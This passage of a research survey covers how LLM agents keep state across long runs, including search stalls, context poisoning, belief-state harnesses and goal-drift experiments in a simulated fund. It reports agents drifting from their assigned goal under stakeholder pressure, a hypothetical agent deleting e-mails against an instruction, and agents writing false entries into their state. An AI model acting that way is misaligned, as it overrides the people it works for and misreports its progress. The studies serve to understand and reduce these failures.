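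The agents still stalled. Liu and Zhu used human judgements of which documents were relevant to each question to check what each search contributed, including any pages the agent opened before the next search. Depending on the agent, between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches added no new evidence. Most of these found nothing relevant, and the rest found documents the agent already had. On one question, Kimi K2.6 made 90 searches and changed direction 54 times without identifying the person it needed, a failure that a program watching for repeated queries would not have caught.

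Wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, and most of the extra searching came after the last useful result. Liu and Zhu regard the extra searching as largely rational, because in 48% to 64% of the wrong runs the agent never found a document containing the answer and so had reason to continue. On this reading, poor queries cause the long history, and the agent would have failed even if its past searches had not harmed the next one.

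### A false belief that stays in the context

Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, describes context poisoning as a failure in which an error enters the context and the model cannot get past it. The best-known example comes from *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built a harness in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue. In the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him a drink bought from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in the original. The agent wrongly concluded that it needed the Tea and spent many hours looking for it.

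The harness could preserve such a belief in several places. It summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns and condensed those summaries every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a list of goals. Every 25 turns, a second copy of Gemini critiqued the play using the same context, which should have caught mistakes but sometimes reinforced them. According to the report, once misinformation had reached the goals and summaries, it could take a very long time to undo. In another case, the agent proposed entering and leaving a house in case that made a guard move.

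The belief about the Tea came from the model's training data, which covered the remakes as well as the original, and not from the history. For a second playthrough, Zhang told the model to act as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This seems to have prevented several false beliefs, though it may also have kept the model from using helpful knowledge. The second run also used a newer version of the model and a finished harness, so the prompt may not be the only cause.

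The agent may therefore have wasted those hours because its goals and summaries kept mentioning the Tea, or because it drew the same wrong idea from its training again and again. Removing every mention of the Tea from the context would test which explanation is right. If the agent started looking for it again, the context was not what sustained the belief. The report adds that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans, but it calls this observation anecdotal.

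Search agents can also fix on a false belief. Liu and Zhu describe a question whose answer was the mountain bluebird of Idaho. One clue mentioned a border with a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took this to mean the place could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, and interpreted the remaining clues to fit. After 38 searches it answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 tested candidate states one at a time against the clues and found the right answer after 37 searches. This way of searching had failed Kimi on the other question, but it worked here because Kimi did not commit to an early guess.

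### Observations that are no longer true

A history can also mislead the model without containing any mistakes. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file at step 1, and at each later step there is a 2% chance that a colleague changes the file. By step 41, the chance that nobody has changed it is 0.98^40, or about 45%. A POMDP accounts for such changes at every update through the transition probabilities T. In a ReAct history, the line that gives the file's contents is the same at step 41 as at step 1, so the model has to infer that it may be out of date.

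In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's history disagrees with the state of its environment. They froze an agent in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, just after it had written to a database. They then independently varied whether the change was really in the database and whether the history reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over from that point. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed.

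| Report in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

When the change was missing, a false report of success lowered performance by 17 points compared with a true report of failure. When the change was present, a false report of failure lowered performance by 10 points, and agents often duplicated work. In tasks where the write had added a new database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The pattern was clear in six of the eight models that Pakhomov and colleagues eventually tested.

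When the history contained a false report of success, the models issued the request again in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the report was true, so they must often have noticed that something was missing. The success and failure reports also differed in more than accuracy, because the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success message was whatever the app normally returns.

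If past errors are harmful, one remedy is to edit them out of the history. Pakhomov and colleagues tried this on a second benchmark, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. They took 319 runs in which the agent had entered a wrong value. They edited only the history and left the wrong value in the grid. They then scored the agent on the share of the next few unfinished squares it got right.

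| History | Score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50.1% |
| With an added note that contains no information | 50.6% |
| With an added note that names the error and gives the right value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 43.7% |

The last two histories both contain the right value, but the one with the note raised the score and the rewritten one lowered it. An agent that reads the rewritten history has no reason to revisit the square, which still holds the wrong value. This cannot fully explain the lower score, because more of the loss came from other squares than from that one. Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the losses on other squares. Most of the note's benefit, by contrast, came from the square it named.

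This need not contradict Sinha and colleagues, whose models did better with a corrected history. In their task, the running total existed only in the conversation, so correcting the text also corrected the state. An agent's mistakes usually have effects outside the context, so although the record of a mistake may be a bad example to imitate, it is also evidence of something that still needs repair. Gumaan's short description of a failed call keeps that evidence and leaves out the text the model might copy.

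### Difficulty, length or the errors themselves?

Many failed runs include behaviour that looks like self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues searched a published collection of failures, annotated with their causes, for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that this pattern accounts for about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. These figures measure how common the pattern is but don't establish its cause, since hard tasks and long runs contain more errors anyway.

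Comparing different agents on the same question removes differences in difficulty. On 366 questions, some of Liu and Zhu's agents found a document containing the answer and others did not. Those that found it were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Where agents disagreed on the answer, the correct ones made 14 fewer searches on average, so harder questions don't fully explain why unsuccessful agents search longer. Agents that repeated queries more often were also less likely to find a document containing the answer. But this link was no longer statistically significant after Liu and Zhu controlled for general differences between the agents, so repetition may just be more common among weaker agents.

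To rule out length as well, an experiment must change the errors but keep the task and the amount of text the same. Sinha and colleagues did this over 100 turns, but their task had no outside world for the errors to affect. Pakhomov and colleagues included such a world and padded the grid histories to equal length, but they changed only one entry at a time. Their models also mostly continued runs begun by other models, so the errors were seldom the model's own. These experiments show that errors in a history can lower later accuracy, and that a single false entry can do so in a realistic task. They leave open how much errors compound over a long run with real tools.

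Agents also recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined runs in which an agent corrected one mistake and later made another. The agent corrected 56.8% of the later mistakes without help. It corrected 76.0% of those that were the same type as the earlier mistake and 47.5% of the rest. If a model continues the pattern in its context, an earlier mistake and correction there could make it more likely to correct the next mistake. The results fit this idea, but they would be much the same if some types of mistake were easier to correct, since an agent that had corrected one mistake of an easy type would probably correct another.

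## Fourth explanation: nothing in the loop maintains the state

Deleted text, long contexts and past errors are all problems with the contents of an agent's context. Kausik and colleagues argue that the loop is also at fault. In a ReAct or IRCoT agent, one model has to track what the agent has found, choose the next action, and judge whether the search is making progress, all in a single pass over the accumulated text. No part of the harness updates or checks the state between passes.

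If this explanation is right, an agent should improve when the harness makes the model write down, after every step, what has been established so far. This should help even when the full history still fits in the context window.

### A decision process for searching agents

The Context Gathering Decision Process is a special case of the POMDP for agents that look things up. It has a task q, such as a user's question, and a hidden body of information c, such as a codebase. When the agent takes an action a_t, it receives the text o_t = F(a_t, c), where F is the observation function, and it pays a cost. One further kind of action ends the episode with an answer, which is either right or wrong. The best policy maximises the average value of

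Success(q, c, answer) − λ Σ_t Cost(a_t)

A larger λ increases the penalty for each search relative to the reward for a correct answer, so the agent should stop sooner. No action changes c, so a fact remains true once the agent has found it. This makes the state easier to maintain than in a task where the agent edits files or moves objects.

A true belief state would assign a probability to every possible version of the codebase. Kausik and colleagues replace it with a list of predicates, which are statements the agent can check, such as "the target function returns a list". The state records which predicates the evidence has settled and which are still open.

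Their ideal agent repeats four operations:

1. Stop? If the settled predicates answer the task, give the answer and end the episode.
2. Act. Otherwise, choose an action that could settle the most important open predicate.
3. Observe. Run the action and collect the result.
4. Update. Add the new facts, mark the predicates they settle, and add any new questions.

Existing harnesses perform all four in some form, but they leave several of them to the model.

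| | IRCoT | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| State | All passages and reasoning sentences | All thoughts, actions and observations |
| Stop | Implicit: the model happens to write an answer | Explicit "finish" action |
| Act | Implicit: the next sentence doubles as a query | Explicit search action |
| Update | Implicit: append the new text | Implicit: append the new text |

ReAct has an explicit action for stopping, but the model must decide when to use it without a list of what is left to do. The model can update the state in a thought, but the loop does not require it to.

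Kausik and colleagues also compare the model's choice of action to Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. The comparison is loose because the model in their experiments always wrote its most probable token, so it drew nothing at random.

### Evidence found in round 2 and unused by round 8

In one IRCoT run, the question was "Who is the mother of the screenwriter of WarGames?" The second round returned a passage that contained the answer: one of the film's writers was the son of the actress Jane Greer. The agent kept searching, and in rounds 8 to 10 it wrote about the screenwriters without mentioning their mothers. It reached its limit of ten rounds and answered wrongly.

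Kausik and colleagues conclude that the agent found the evidence but never stored it in a lasting form. A good written state would have included Jane Greer's name from round 2 onwards. The run also fits other explanations. The model may have overlooked the passage among many similar ones, or continued the pattern of its own earlier sentences, which had not mentioned her. To distinguish these explanations, we would need an experiment that changes how the agent keeps its state.

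### Keeping, wiping and replacing the memory

They ran that experiment on IRCoT, ReAct, and two other harnesses. In MemGPT, the model edits a block of memory through tool calls. Iter-RetGen drafts an answer, searches again with the draft, and repeats this for four rounds without keeping a history. The agents answered 1,275 questions about long conversations (LoCoMo), 500 that each combine two to four facts from Wikipedia (MuSiQue), and 260 about code repositories (SWE-QA-Pro). They all ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and the larger GPT-4o graded their answers.

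Each harness ran first with its normal memory. In the wiped version, the prompt contained only the question and the latest observation. Iter-RetGen had no history to wipe. In the remaining versions, a separate call to gpt-4o-mini took the old state and each new observation as input and added whatever was new to the state. If the state grew beyond ten items, another call cut it to six. This state replaced the history in the agent's next prompt, either as free text or as JSON.

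| Questions | Harness | Normal memory | Free-text state | JSON state | Wiped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | IRCoT | 63.0 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 57.2 |
| | ReAct | 65.1 | 66.6 | 65.7 | 59.4 |
| | Iter-RetGen | 67.3 | 65.9 | 65.0 | – |
| | MemGPT | 57.2 | 62.5 | 65.4 | 56.5 |
| MuSiQue | IRCoT | 14.4 | 25.9 | 21.1 | 9.0 |
| | ReAct | 29.6 | 36.8 | 30.1 | 12.2 |
| | Iter-RetGen | 37.1 | 39.6 | 33.8 | – |
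| | MemGPT | 31.4 | 34.4 | 29.6 | 30.6 |
| Code | IRCoT | 27.3 | 34.6 | 33.3 | 31.7 |
| | ReAct | 39.8 | 43.0 | 37.3 | 33.7 |
| | Iter-RetGen | 50.9 | 51.4 | 48.4 | – |
| | MemGPT | 48.9 | 47.7 | 42.3 | 43.6 |

Wiping the history hurt ReAct most on MuSiQue, where the agent has to combine facts from different searches. Its score fell from 29.6 to 12.2, and it almost always used all seven of its allowed search rounds. With a free-text state it scored 36.8, more than with its full history. IRCoT followed the same pattern, scoring 14.4 with its full history, 9.0 with the history wiped and 25.9 with a free-text state. Across all twelve rows, free text beat the full history ten times, six of them by a statistically significant margin, and was never significantly worse.

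On the code questions, IRCoT scored higher with no history (31.7) than with its accumulated text (27.3), and this difference was also significant. An ideal reasoner could never do worse with more information, because it could ignore what it did not need.

### Where did the gain come from?

Early evidence probably never fell out of the context window in the MuSiQue runs, so preventing its loss is unlikely to explain the gains there, although Kausik and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to this. The longest runs had 12 rounds, and IRCoT was limited to ten. At the standard setting of five passages per search, IRCoT could collect at most 50 passages. To fill gpt-4o-mini's 128,000-token window, those passages would have had to average about 2,500 tokens each, and a Wikipedia paragraph is far shorter. The harness could have imposed a lower limit, as the original IRCoT did with its cap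 of 15 paragraphs, but Kausik and colleagues mention no such limit and report no run that lost text.

Context rot is a better candidate, but the paper's own checks give it little support. If long contexts were the problem, a written state should help more when each search returns more text. For IRCoT on the conversation questions, a free-text state gained 2.0 points over the full history with three passages per search, 2.4 with five, and 0.1 with ten. Both versions improved with more passages. On MuSiQue, IRCoT's gain was 15.0 points on questions that needed two facts and at most 5.5 on those that needed four, although the longer chains should have put more strain on its memory.

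Another possible explanation is the extra reading. In the versions with a written state, a separate call examines every observation to determine what it adds to the answer. The agent that keeps its full history has no such call. An experiment would have to add the notes while keeping the history to separate the benefit of making notes from the benefit of removing old text.

*ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) included that condition. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 on six interactive tasks, such as guessing a hidden word or diagnosing a customer's problem. One version of each agent kept its full history, another kept the history and also wrote a belief state before each action, and the third acted on the belief state alone. Adding a belief state to the full history rarely helped on these tasks and sometimes made the agent much worse. With the belief state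 alone, Gemini did at least as well as with its full history on most tasks, but the DeepSeek models usually lost accuracy.

Removing old text can help for reasons unrelated to memory. In a murder mystery, Gemini did much better with the belief state alone because, with its full history, it tended to keep gathering clues until it ran out of steps. In Kausik and colleagues' MuSiQue runs, ReAct averaged about the same number of rounds with the history (5.1) as with free text (5.2). IRCoT's average rose from 5.9 to 6.9, so some of its gain may come from the additional searches.

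Iter-RetGen raises a further difficulty for this account. It keeps no record of past rounds, yet with its normal design it outscored ReAct with a free-text state on all three datasets, narrowly on two and by almost eight points on code. In 986 of the 1,275 conversation runs, it issued at least two pairs of nearly identical consecutive queries, but it still had the highest conversation score in the table. Each draft answer shapes the next search, so some information does pass between rounds. But an agent can do well on these questions without an explicit list of facts and open predicates.

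### Free text against structured state

Free text beat JSON in 11 of the 12 rows, and the difference was significant in seven. Kausik and colleagues attribute this to JSON's fixed fields. For IRCoT and ReAct, between 38% and 57% of all open questions in the JSON states noted that there was "no evidence" for something. An agent that reads these entries may conclude that it cannot answer a question when it just has not looked in the right place.

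However, the two versions also had different instructions. The JSON prompt included the instruction to "state precisely what has NOT been found", which produced these entries. The free-text prompt had instructions to record new findings and quotations worth keeping, but no section for open questions. The most successful state was closer to reading notes than to the record of settled and open predicates that the theory requires. This is good evidence that agents should write down what they learn, but only weak evidence that they should also track what they still have to find out.

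Recording missing evidence did help in one situation, when the question had no correct answer. 440 of the conversation questions had swapped names that made them unanswerable, and the agent was supposed to say so. The JSON state raised MemGPT's score on these questions by 33.2 points and ReAct's by 4.6. Free text lowered ReAct's score on them by 6.4 points but raised it by 5.8 on the questions that had an answer.

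*State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) tested formats more directly. A program described the current position in a game, so the descriptions contained no mistakes and differed only in form. In the Towers of Hanoi with three disks, Llama-3.3-70B placed 67% of the disks on the goal peg when it read the position in sentences, 27% when it read a JSON-like dictionary, and 22% when it read a grid of numbers. Some models treated the −1 that marked an empty place in the grid as a disk. DeepSeek-R1-14B did better with the dictionary (45%) than with sentences (33%), but the difference was within the margin of error. Plain language was the safest choice overall, although most of these models are small and all are now old.

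### Letting a program decide when to stop

The other remedy that Kausik and colleagues propose has a program judge progress instead of the model. After each round, the program measures the word overlap between the latest query and recent ones, and the proportion of retrieved passages that are new. In the best setting, it ended the search after two consecutive rounds with an overlap of at least 0.6 and at most 30% new passages. A final call then generated an answer from what the agent had gathered.

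This stopping gate worked best for IRCoT on the code questions, where it stopped 80% of the runs early, saved 39% of the tokens and raised the score by 16.2 points. When gpt-4o-mini decided when to stop instead, and was told to continue unless it had concrete evidence of stagnation, token use more than doubled and the score fell by 3.3 points. With a neutral prompt, it stopped too soon and the score fell by 5.0 points.

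Earlier stopping alone can hardly explain a 16-point gain. The gate also replaces the agent's answer with one from a fresh call, and Trivedi and colleagues had found that a separate reader usually improved IRCoT's answers. For ReAct with its full history, the gate changed scores by only 0.2 to 2.3 points and slightly increased the cost.

### Training models to maintain a state

The gpt-4o-mini agents had not been trained to write or use a state. Three other projects trained small open models to do so and compared them with models trained to use their full histories.

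ABBEL splits each step into two calls:

b_t ~ π(· | instructions, b_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

a_t ~ π(· | instructions, b_t)

In the first call, the model writes the new belief state b_t from the old one, the last action and its result. In the second, it chooses the next action from b_t alone. Lidayan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful runs.

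Agent-BRACE uses two separate models, one to write the belief state and one to act on it. Singh and colleagues represent the belief state as short claims, each with one of seven labels, from "confirmed" through "probable" and "doubtful" to "unknown". The labels preserve some of the uncertainty that an ordinary summary discards. Singh and colleagues trained both models on a text adventure with a limit of 15 turns, then tested them on that game and two others with a limit of 100 turns.

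*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) keeps a belief state without rewriting a summary at every step. The state contains the task, a description of the current stage, the actions already tried in that stage, the actions available, and selected observations. In a single call, the model decides whether to keep the last observation, names the current stage, and chooses an action. The list of attempted actions prevents the agent from repeating an action just because its stage has not changed.

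| Method and model | Task | Full history | Explicit state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBEL, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 questions at once, number correct | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| | 8 questions at once | 2.54 | 2.40 |
| | 16 questions at once | 3.06 | 3.57 |
| | Writing code with a user, tests passed | 52.6% | 46.6% |
| Agent-BRACE, Qwen2.5-3B | Average of three text games | 58.3% | 72.8% |
| Agent-BRACE, Qwen3-4B | Average of three text games | 74.0% | 79.3% |
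| | Cooking game only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| PABU, Llama-3.2-1B | ALFWorld | 84.5% | 90.0% |

The full-history agent did better than ABBEL on the shorter question sets, the coding task and the cooking game with the larger model. ABBEL did better only with 16 questions, where its context reached about 1,000 tokens and the full-history agent's about 9,600. Neither agent had trained on more than two questions at a time. A short belief state keeps the input close to its training length, while a full history makes it much longer. Poor generalisation to long inputs could explain the result, and training on longer tasks might remove ABBEL's advantage.

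Agent-BRACE also had training that the full-history agent lacked. Its belief model first learned from examples written by GPT-5.4 mini. During reinforcement learning, another model rewarded it for claims that matched the actual state of the game, while the full-history agent was rewarded only for winning. Without the rewards for accurate beliefs, the 4-billion-parameter version's average fell from 79.3% to 60.8%, well below the full-history agent's 74.0%. The smaller version barely changed, at 71.3%. When Singh and colleagues did not train the belief model alongside the acting model, both sizes did worse than the full-history agent. Replacing the labelled claims with an ordinary summary lowered the averages to 39.4% and 45.3%, but the summariser also lacked this training, so the drop is weak evidence for the value of the labels. A better test kept the training and reduced the seven labels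 to two. The smaller version lost 4.5 points and the larger one lost 14.

PABU's 8-billion-parameter model scored 81.0% across eight environments, against 65.4% for the best full-history agent trained on the same collection of runs. But Jiang and colleagues had also improved the training examples by replacing unhelpful actions with useful ones. The ALFWorld row in the table separates the two changes. The full-history agent scored 48.5% with the original examples and 84.5% with the improved ones, and explicit state added another 5.5 points, so most of the gain there came from better examples. In the eight-environment comparison, the full-history agent still scored higher on the weather tasks (60% against 35%) and the film tasks (90% against 75%).

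A method that does well in its own tests may fail elsewhere. When Singh and colleagues trained PABU on their text adventure, it did well on that game but solved only about a third of the cooking tasks. They suggest that cooking is a poor fit for PABU's assumption of steady progress from one stage to the next.

### How errors in a written state spread

A model that misreads its full history at one step can still read it correctly at the next, because the original text is still there. If it makes the same mistake while updating a written state, the mistake becomes part of the state, and the harness discards the observation that would have exposed it. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of losing or corrupting a particular fact. The chance that the fact survives 50 updates is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A model with the full history and a 1% chance of misreading that fact would have a 99% chance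 of getting it right at step 50.

Lidayan and colleagues found such errors in the word and code games. In some runs the model wrongly ruled out secret codes with repeated characters, and in others it recorded guesses and results that had never occurred. These errors then passed from one state to the next. The agent sometimes corrected itself after a contradictory observation, but by then it might have wasted too many turns to win.

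They also found that agents repeated useless actions. In one task, the agent asks a customer questions to diagnose a fault. If the customer answers "I'm not sure", the agent learns nothing about the fault and may leave its belief state unchanged. The call that chooses the next action then receives the same input as before, so the agent is likely to repeat the question. A full history would at least include the earlier question. A belief state therefore has to record the agent's failed attempts as well as its knowledge of the world. PABU does this with a list of attempted actions.

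Wong and colleagues estimated how much update errors lower performance by comparing summaries written by a model with perfect ones written by a program. On the Towers of Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with its full history, 0.49 with its own summaries and 0.57 with perfect ones. For Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 0.15, 0.23 and 0.27. Both models therefore did better with their own summaries than with the full history, despite the errors, and better still when the errors were removed. A third, very small model fell from 0.20 with its history to zero with perfect summaries, so it could not use the information even when it was correct. In navigation tasks, weaker models sometimes recorded that they had picked up an object when they had not, and then stopped as if the task were complete.

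Accurate uncertainty labels could limit the damage, because an agent can recheck a claim marked "possible". Singh and colleagues scored Agent-BRACE's labels with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, where lower is better. The score improved as evidence came in, from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 after 14 steps. That is still worse than the 0.25 an agent would score by giving every claim a probability of 50%. Part of the error may come from the scoring, which counted "unknown" as a probability of zero.

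### Belief trapping

The most thorough attempt to maintain a state is Progression of States, or PoS, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026. Its belief state is

B_t = (W_t, G, Δ_t^E, Δ_t^A)

W_t describes the relevant objects, their conditions and how they are related, and G is the goal. The last two entries list what the agent still has to find out and what it still has to accomplish. The agent works on one of these gaps at a time. After each observation it proposes an update. A separate call checks the proposal for claims without evidence and for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed.

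A consistent state does not guarantee progress. Luo and colleagues use the term belief trapping for an agent that keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. PoS looks for it in the last eight updates, using three quantities between 0 and 1. P is the share of gaps that were open at the start of this period and stayed open throughout. S is the share of updates that brought no progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the state returned to an earlier condition. They combine into a health score:

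H = 1 − P · max(S, R)

PoS calculates this separately for the two kinds of gap and takes the lower result as H. It treats the agent as trapped if H is 0.25 or less. For example, suppose all four of an agent's questions are still open after eight updates, six of which brought no progress. Then P is 1, S is 0.75 and, if R is no larger than S, H is 0.25, so the agent counts as trapped. If it had answered one of the four questions, P would be 0.75 and H would be 0.44, so it would not count as trapped.

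PoS is meant to redirect an unproductive search, whereas the gate of Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus ends it. In one case, an agent had to find out why requests to an inventory service were slow. Further log searches did not help it determine whether the service was waiting for a database or was itself overloaded. At step 22, PoS prompted it to avoid repeating those searches and look for evidence to distinguish the two explanations. After three more unhelpful actions, the agent checked processor activity, and at step 27 it correctly identified a memory problem in the service.

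Luo and colleagues tested PoS with three models from 2026 on four benchmarks. RCA-100 contains 103 faults in software systems like the one above, and ClinDiag contains medical cases. Each cell shows the success rate with the full history, then with PoS.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.7-Plus | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7% → 88.8% | 81.3% → 94.0% | 93.3% → 97.0% |
| LOCA-bench | 43.6% → 56.4% | 69.7% → 74.3% | 62.9% → 70.9% |
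| RCA-100 | 24.3% → 38.8% | 36.9% → 51.5% | 32.0% → 49.5% |
| ClinDiag | 38.9% → 45.0% | 49.2% → 54.8% | 46.9% → 52.2% |

PoS won all twelve comparisons, which makes this the strongest evidence for an explicit state in newer models. In the largest LOCA-bench environments, with 256,000 tokens of material, it beat the best alternative by 10.7 to 16.0 points. Its state was highly structured, so the failure of JSON with gpt-4o-mini does not rule out structured states in general.

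The checks on the state mattered as much as the state itself. Without the consistency check, PoS scored slightly below the full history on LOCA-bench with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. LongHorizon-Harness, another method that keeps an explicit record of requirements and facts, scored below the full history in three of the twelve comparisons. Removing trapping detection and the recovery that follows it lowered Qwen3.7-Plus's success rate on ALFWorld from 88.8% to 73.1%. But trapping does not always mean failure. On RCA-100, PoS detected it in 74% of Kimi K3's runs and 53% of GLM-5.3's, yet Kimi K3 solved slightly more cases.

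These results complicate the idea that a model should not judge its own progress. In ALFWorld and LOCA-bench, the same language model chooses the actions and decides whether each update counts as progress. It judges progress in a separate call with a narrow question, which may be easier than doing so while planning the next step. But gpt-4o-mini also had separate calls and judged badly, so the difference may equally be due to the models.

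### What the extra calls cost

On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, an agent with its full history used about 356,000 tokens per case, while PoS used 1.8 million, or 5.06 times as many. The agent that chose the actions in PoS used 21% fewer tokens than the full-history agent because it read a compact state, but updating that state took 697,000 tokens and checking it took 822,000.

Simpler methods add much less overhead. Kausik and colleagues found that the calls that trimmed an overgrown state used 11.4% of the tokens in the runs that needed them, and four runs in five needed none. PABU makes one call per step. In the ALFWorld comparison, it cut input tokens from 1.02 million to 0.50 million but produced 72% more output tokens, which commercial services usually charge for at a higher rate. ABBEL's short contexts save memory in each call, but it needs two calls per step instead of one.

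Token counts also flatter the explicit state slightly, because each rewrite invalidates the key-value cache from that point in the prompt onwards.

Luo and colleagues did not give the full-history agent the same token budget as PoS. With five times as many tokens, the agent could have attempted each case several times and taken the most common answer, or checked its conclusion before submitting it. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the explicit state rather than the additional computation.

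## Do agents forget their goals, or are they drawn away from them?

PoS and similar methods give the goal its own entry in the agent's written state. This makes sense if agents would otherwise lose track of the goal. Researchers call that problem goal drift, in which an agent's actions move further and further from the goal its user set. At least three different faults can cause it, although it looks like forgetting.

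If the inbox-tidying agent from the earlier example deletes fifty e-mails without confirmation, the instruction forbidding this may be missing from its context, because the harness dropped it or a summary left it out. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that compaction erases constraints silently, though a harness can prevent this by pinning the instruction.

The agent may also ignore an instruction that is still in its context. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) calls this behavioral state decay, in which a fact that the user stated or the agent observed later stops influencing the agent's decisions.

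Finally, the agent may take the instruction into account but give more weight to something else, such as a later message or a habit from training. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tests whether social pressure in conversations overrides a constraint that the model still remembers.

| Fault | Is the goal in the context? | What should help | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | Putting the text back | The agent cannot state the goal |
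| Ignored | Yes | Repeating the goal late in the context | Lapses occur even when nothing conflicts with the goal |
| Outweighed | Yes | Removing the conflict, or stating which goal has priority | Lapses follow the direction of the conflicting pull |

An agent that has forgotten its goal can show some of the same signs as one that has been drawn away from it. Repeating the goal makes it easier to find and also marks it as important, so a reminder that works does not show whether the agent had overlooked the goal or given it too little weight.

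### A fund manager under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built a trading simulation that later studies have reused. The agent manages a portfolio at a fictional investment firm. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives new share prices and can buy and sell. The stocks fall into two groups, one for each goal, so money spent on one goal is not available for the other.

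Over 30 quarters, the agent receives messages that favour the competing goal, but never an instruction to change its own. If its goal is low emissions, it may read about rivals' high returns, or get e-mails from stakeholders who argue that more profit would help pension funds. Other messages contain unrelated technical questions. Once the agent starts to drift, it also receives favourable news articles about its new strategy.

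To measure drift, Arike and colleagues ran the same agent without this pressure as a baseline. In each run they calculated

φ = money invested in stocks that serve the goal / total budget available

and the drift score is

D = φ_baseline − φ_pressure, or 0 if the difference is negative

If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 random seeds, which determined the messages the agent received. Because negative differences count as zero, random variation can only raise the average. For example, two pairs of runs with differences of 0.1 and −0.1 would have an average score of 0.05, even though there was no overall drift.

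Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal. These models date from 2024, and the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers advised against using the test to compare future models.

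Stating the goal more strongly reduced drift scores significantly for every model and both goals, in most cases to near zero. The stronger wording described the goal as the agent's "one and only goal", with instructions to spend its whole budget on it and ignore the competing goal completely.

This is hard to explain by forgetting, because both versions of the goal were at the start of the context, equally far from the agent's latest decision. The main difference was that the stronger version included instructions for what to do if the goals conflicted. Without those instructions, the agent had to decide how much a stakeholder's wishes should count, and a human fund manager who received the same e-mails might also have changed course. The pressure was also most effective when the messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers had trained the models to value.

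### Length or habit?

In a harder version of the test, the system prompt set low emissions as the final goal but told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The agent had to check the fund's size with a tool, notice when it passed the threshold, and switch to the emissions goal. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and the next ten quarters counted towards the score. Arike and colleagues used the strong statement of the goal throughout.

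Another score measured drift through inaction, since the agent now held stocks that it should sell. This score is the share of the final portfolio in the wrong stocks, minus the same share in the baseline run. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought almost entirely the right stocks but failed to sell many of the wrong ones.

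At the end of the runs that combined switching with pressure, Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal. Sonnet never named a wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. So GPT-4o mini had in some sense lost track of its goal, even though it was still in the system prompt.

Arike and colleagues ran three further experiments to find the cause. To test length alone, they replaced the profit phase with a single message that repeated one token until it was equally long. Drift was much lower than in the original test, except in Haiku's inaction score. So distance between the goal and the decision was not enough to cause the original drift. But a repeated token competes much less for attention than a hundred pages of trading records, so the experiment does not rule out context rot.

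In another test, Arike and colleagues kept the messages to the agent but replaced all its replies with random strings. An agent that copied its earlier behaviour would keep writing nonsense and fail to invest, which counts as maximum drift. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and models that had drifted more in the original test tended to drift more in this one too. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

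Another experiment swapped the histories of two models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a profit phase written by Sonnet, and Sonnet bought wrong stocks for the first time when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini. Again, most of the differences were not significant, and Sonnet remained much better in both cases.

Together, the experiments suggest that an agent's goal competes with the example of its own past behaviour, much as in self-conditioning. Here, though, the past behaviour was correct at the time, and the agent has to stop doing something it has done dozens of times on instruction.

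### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models. They changed the drift score to describe the current portfolio instead of all investments so far:

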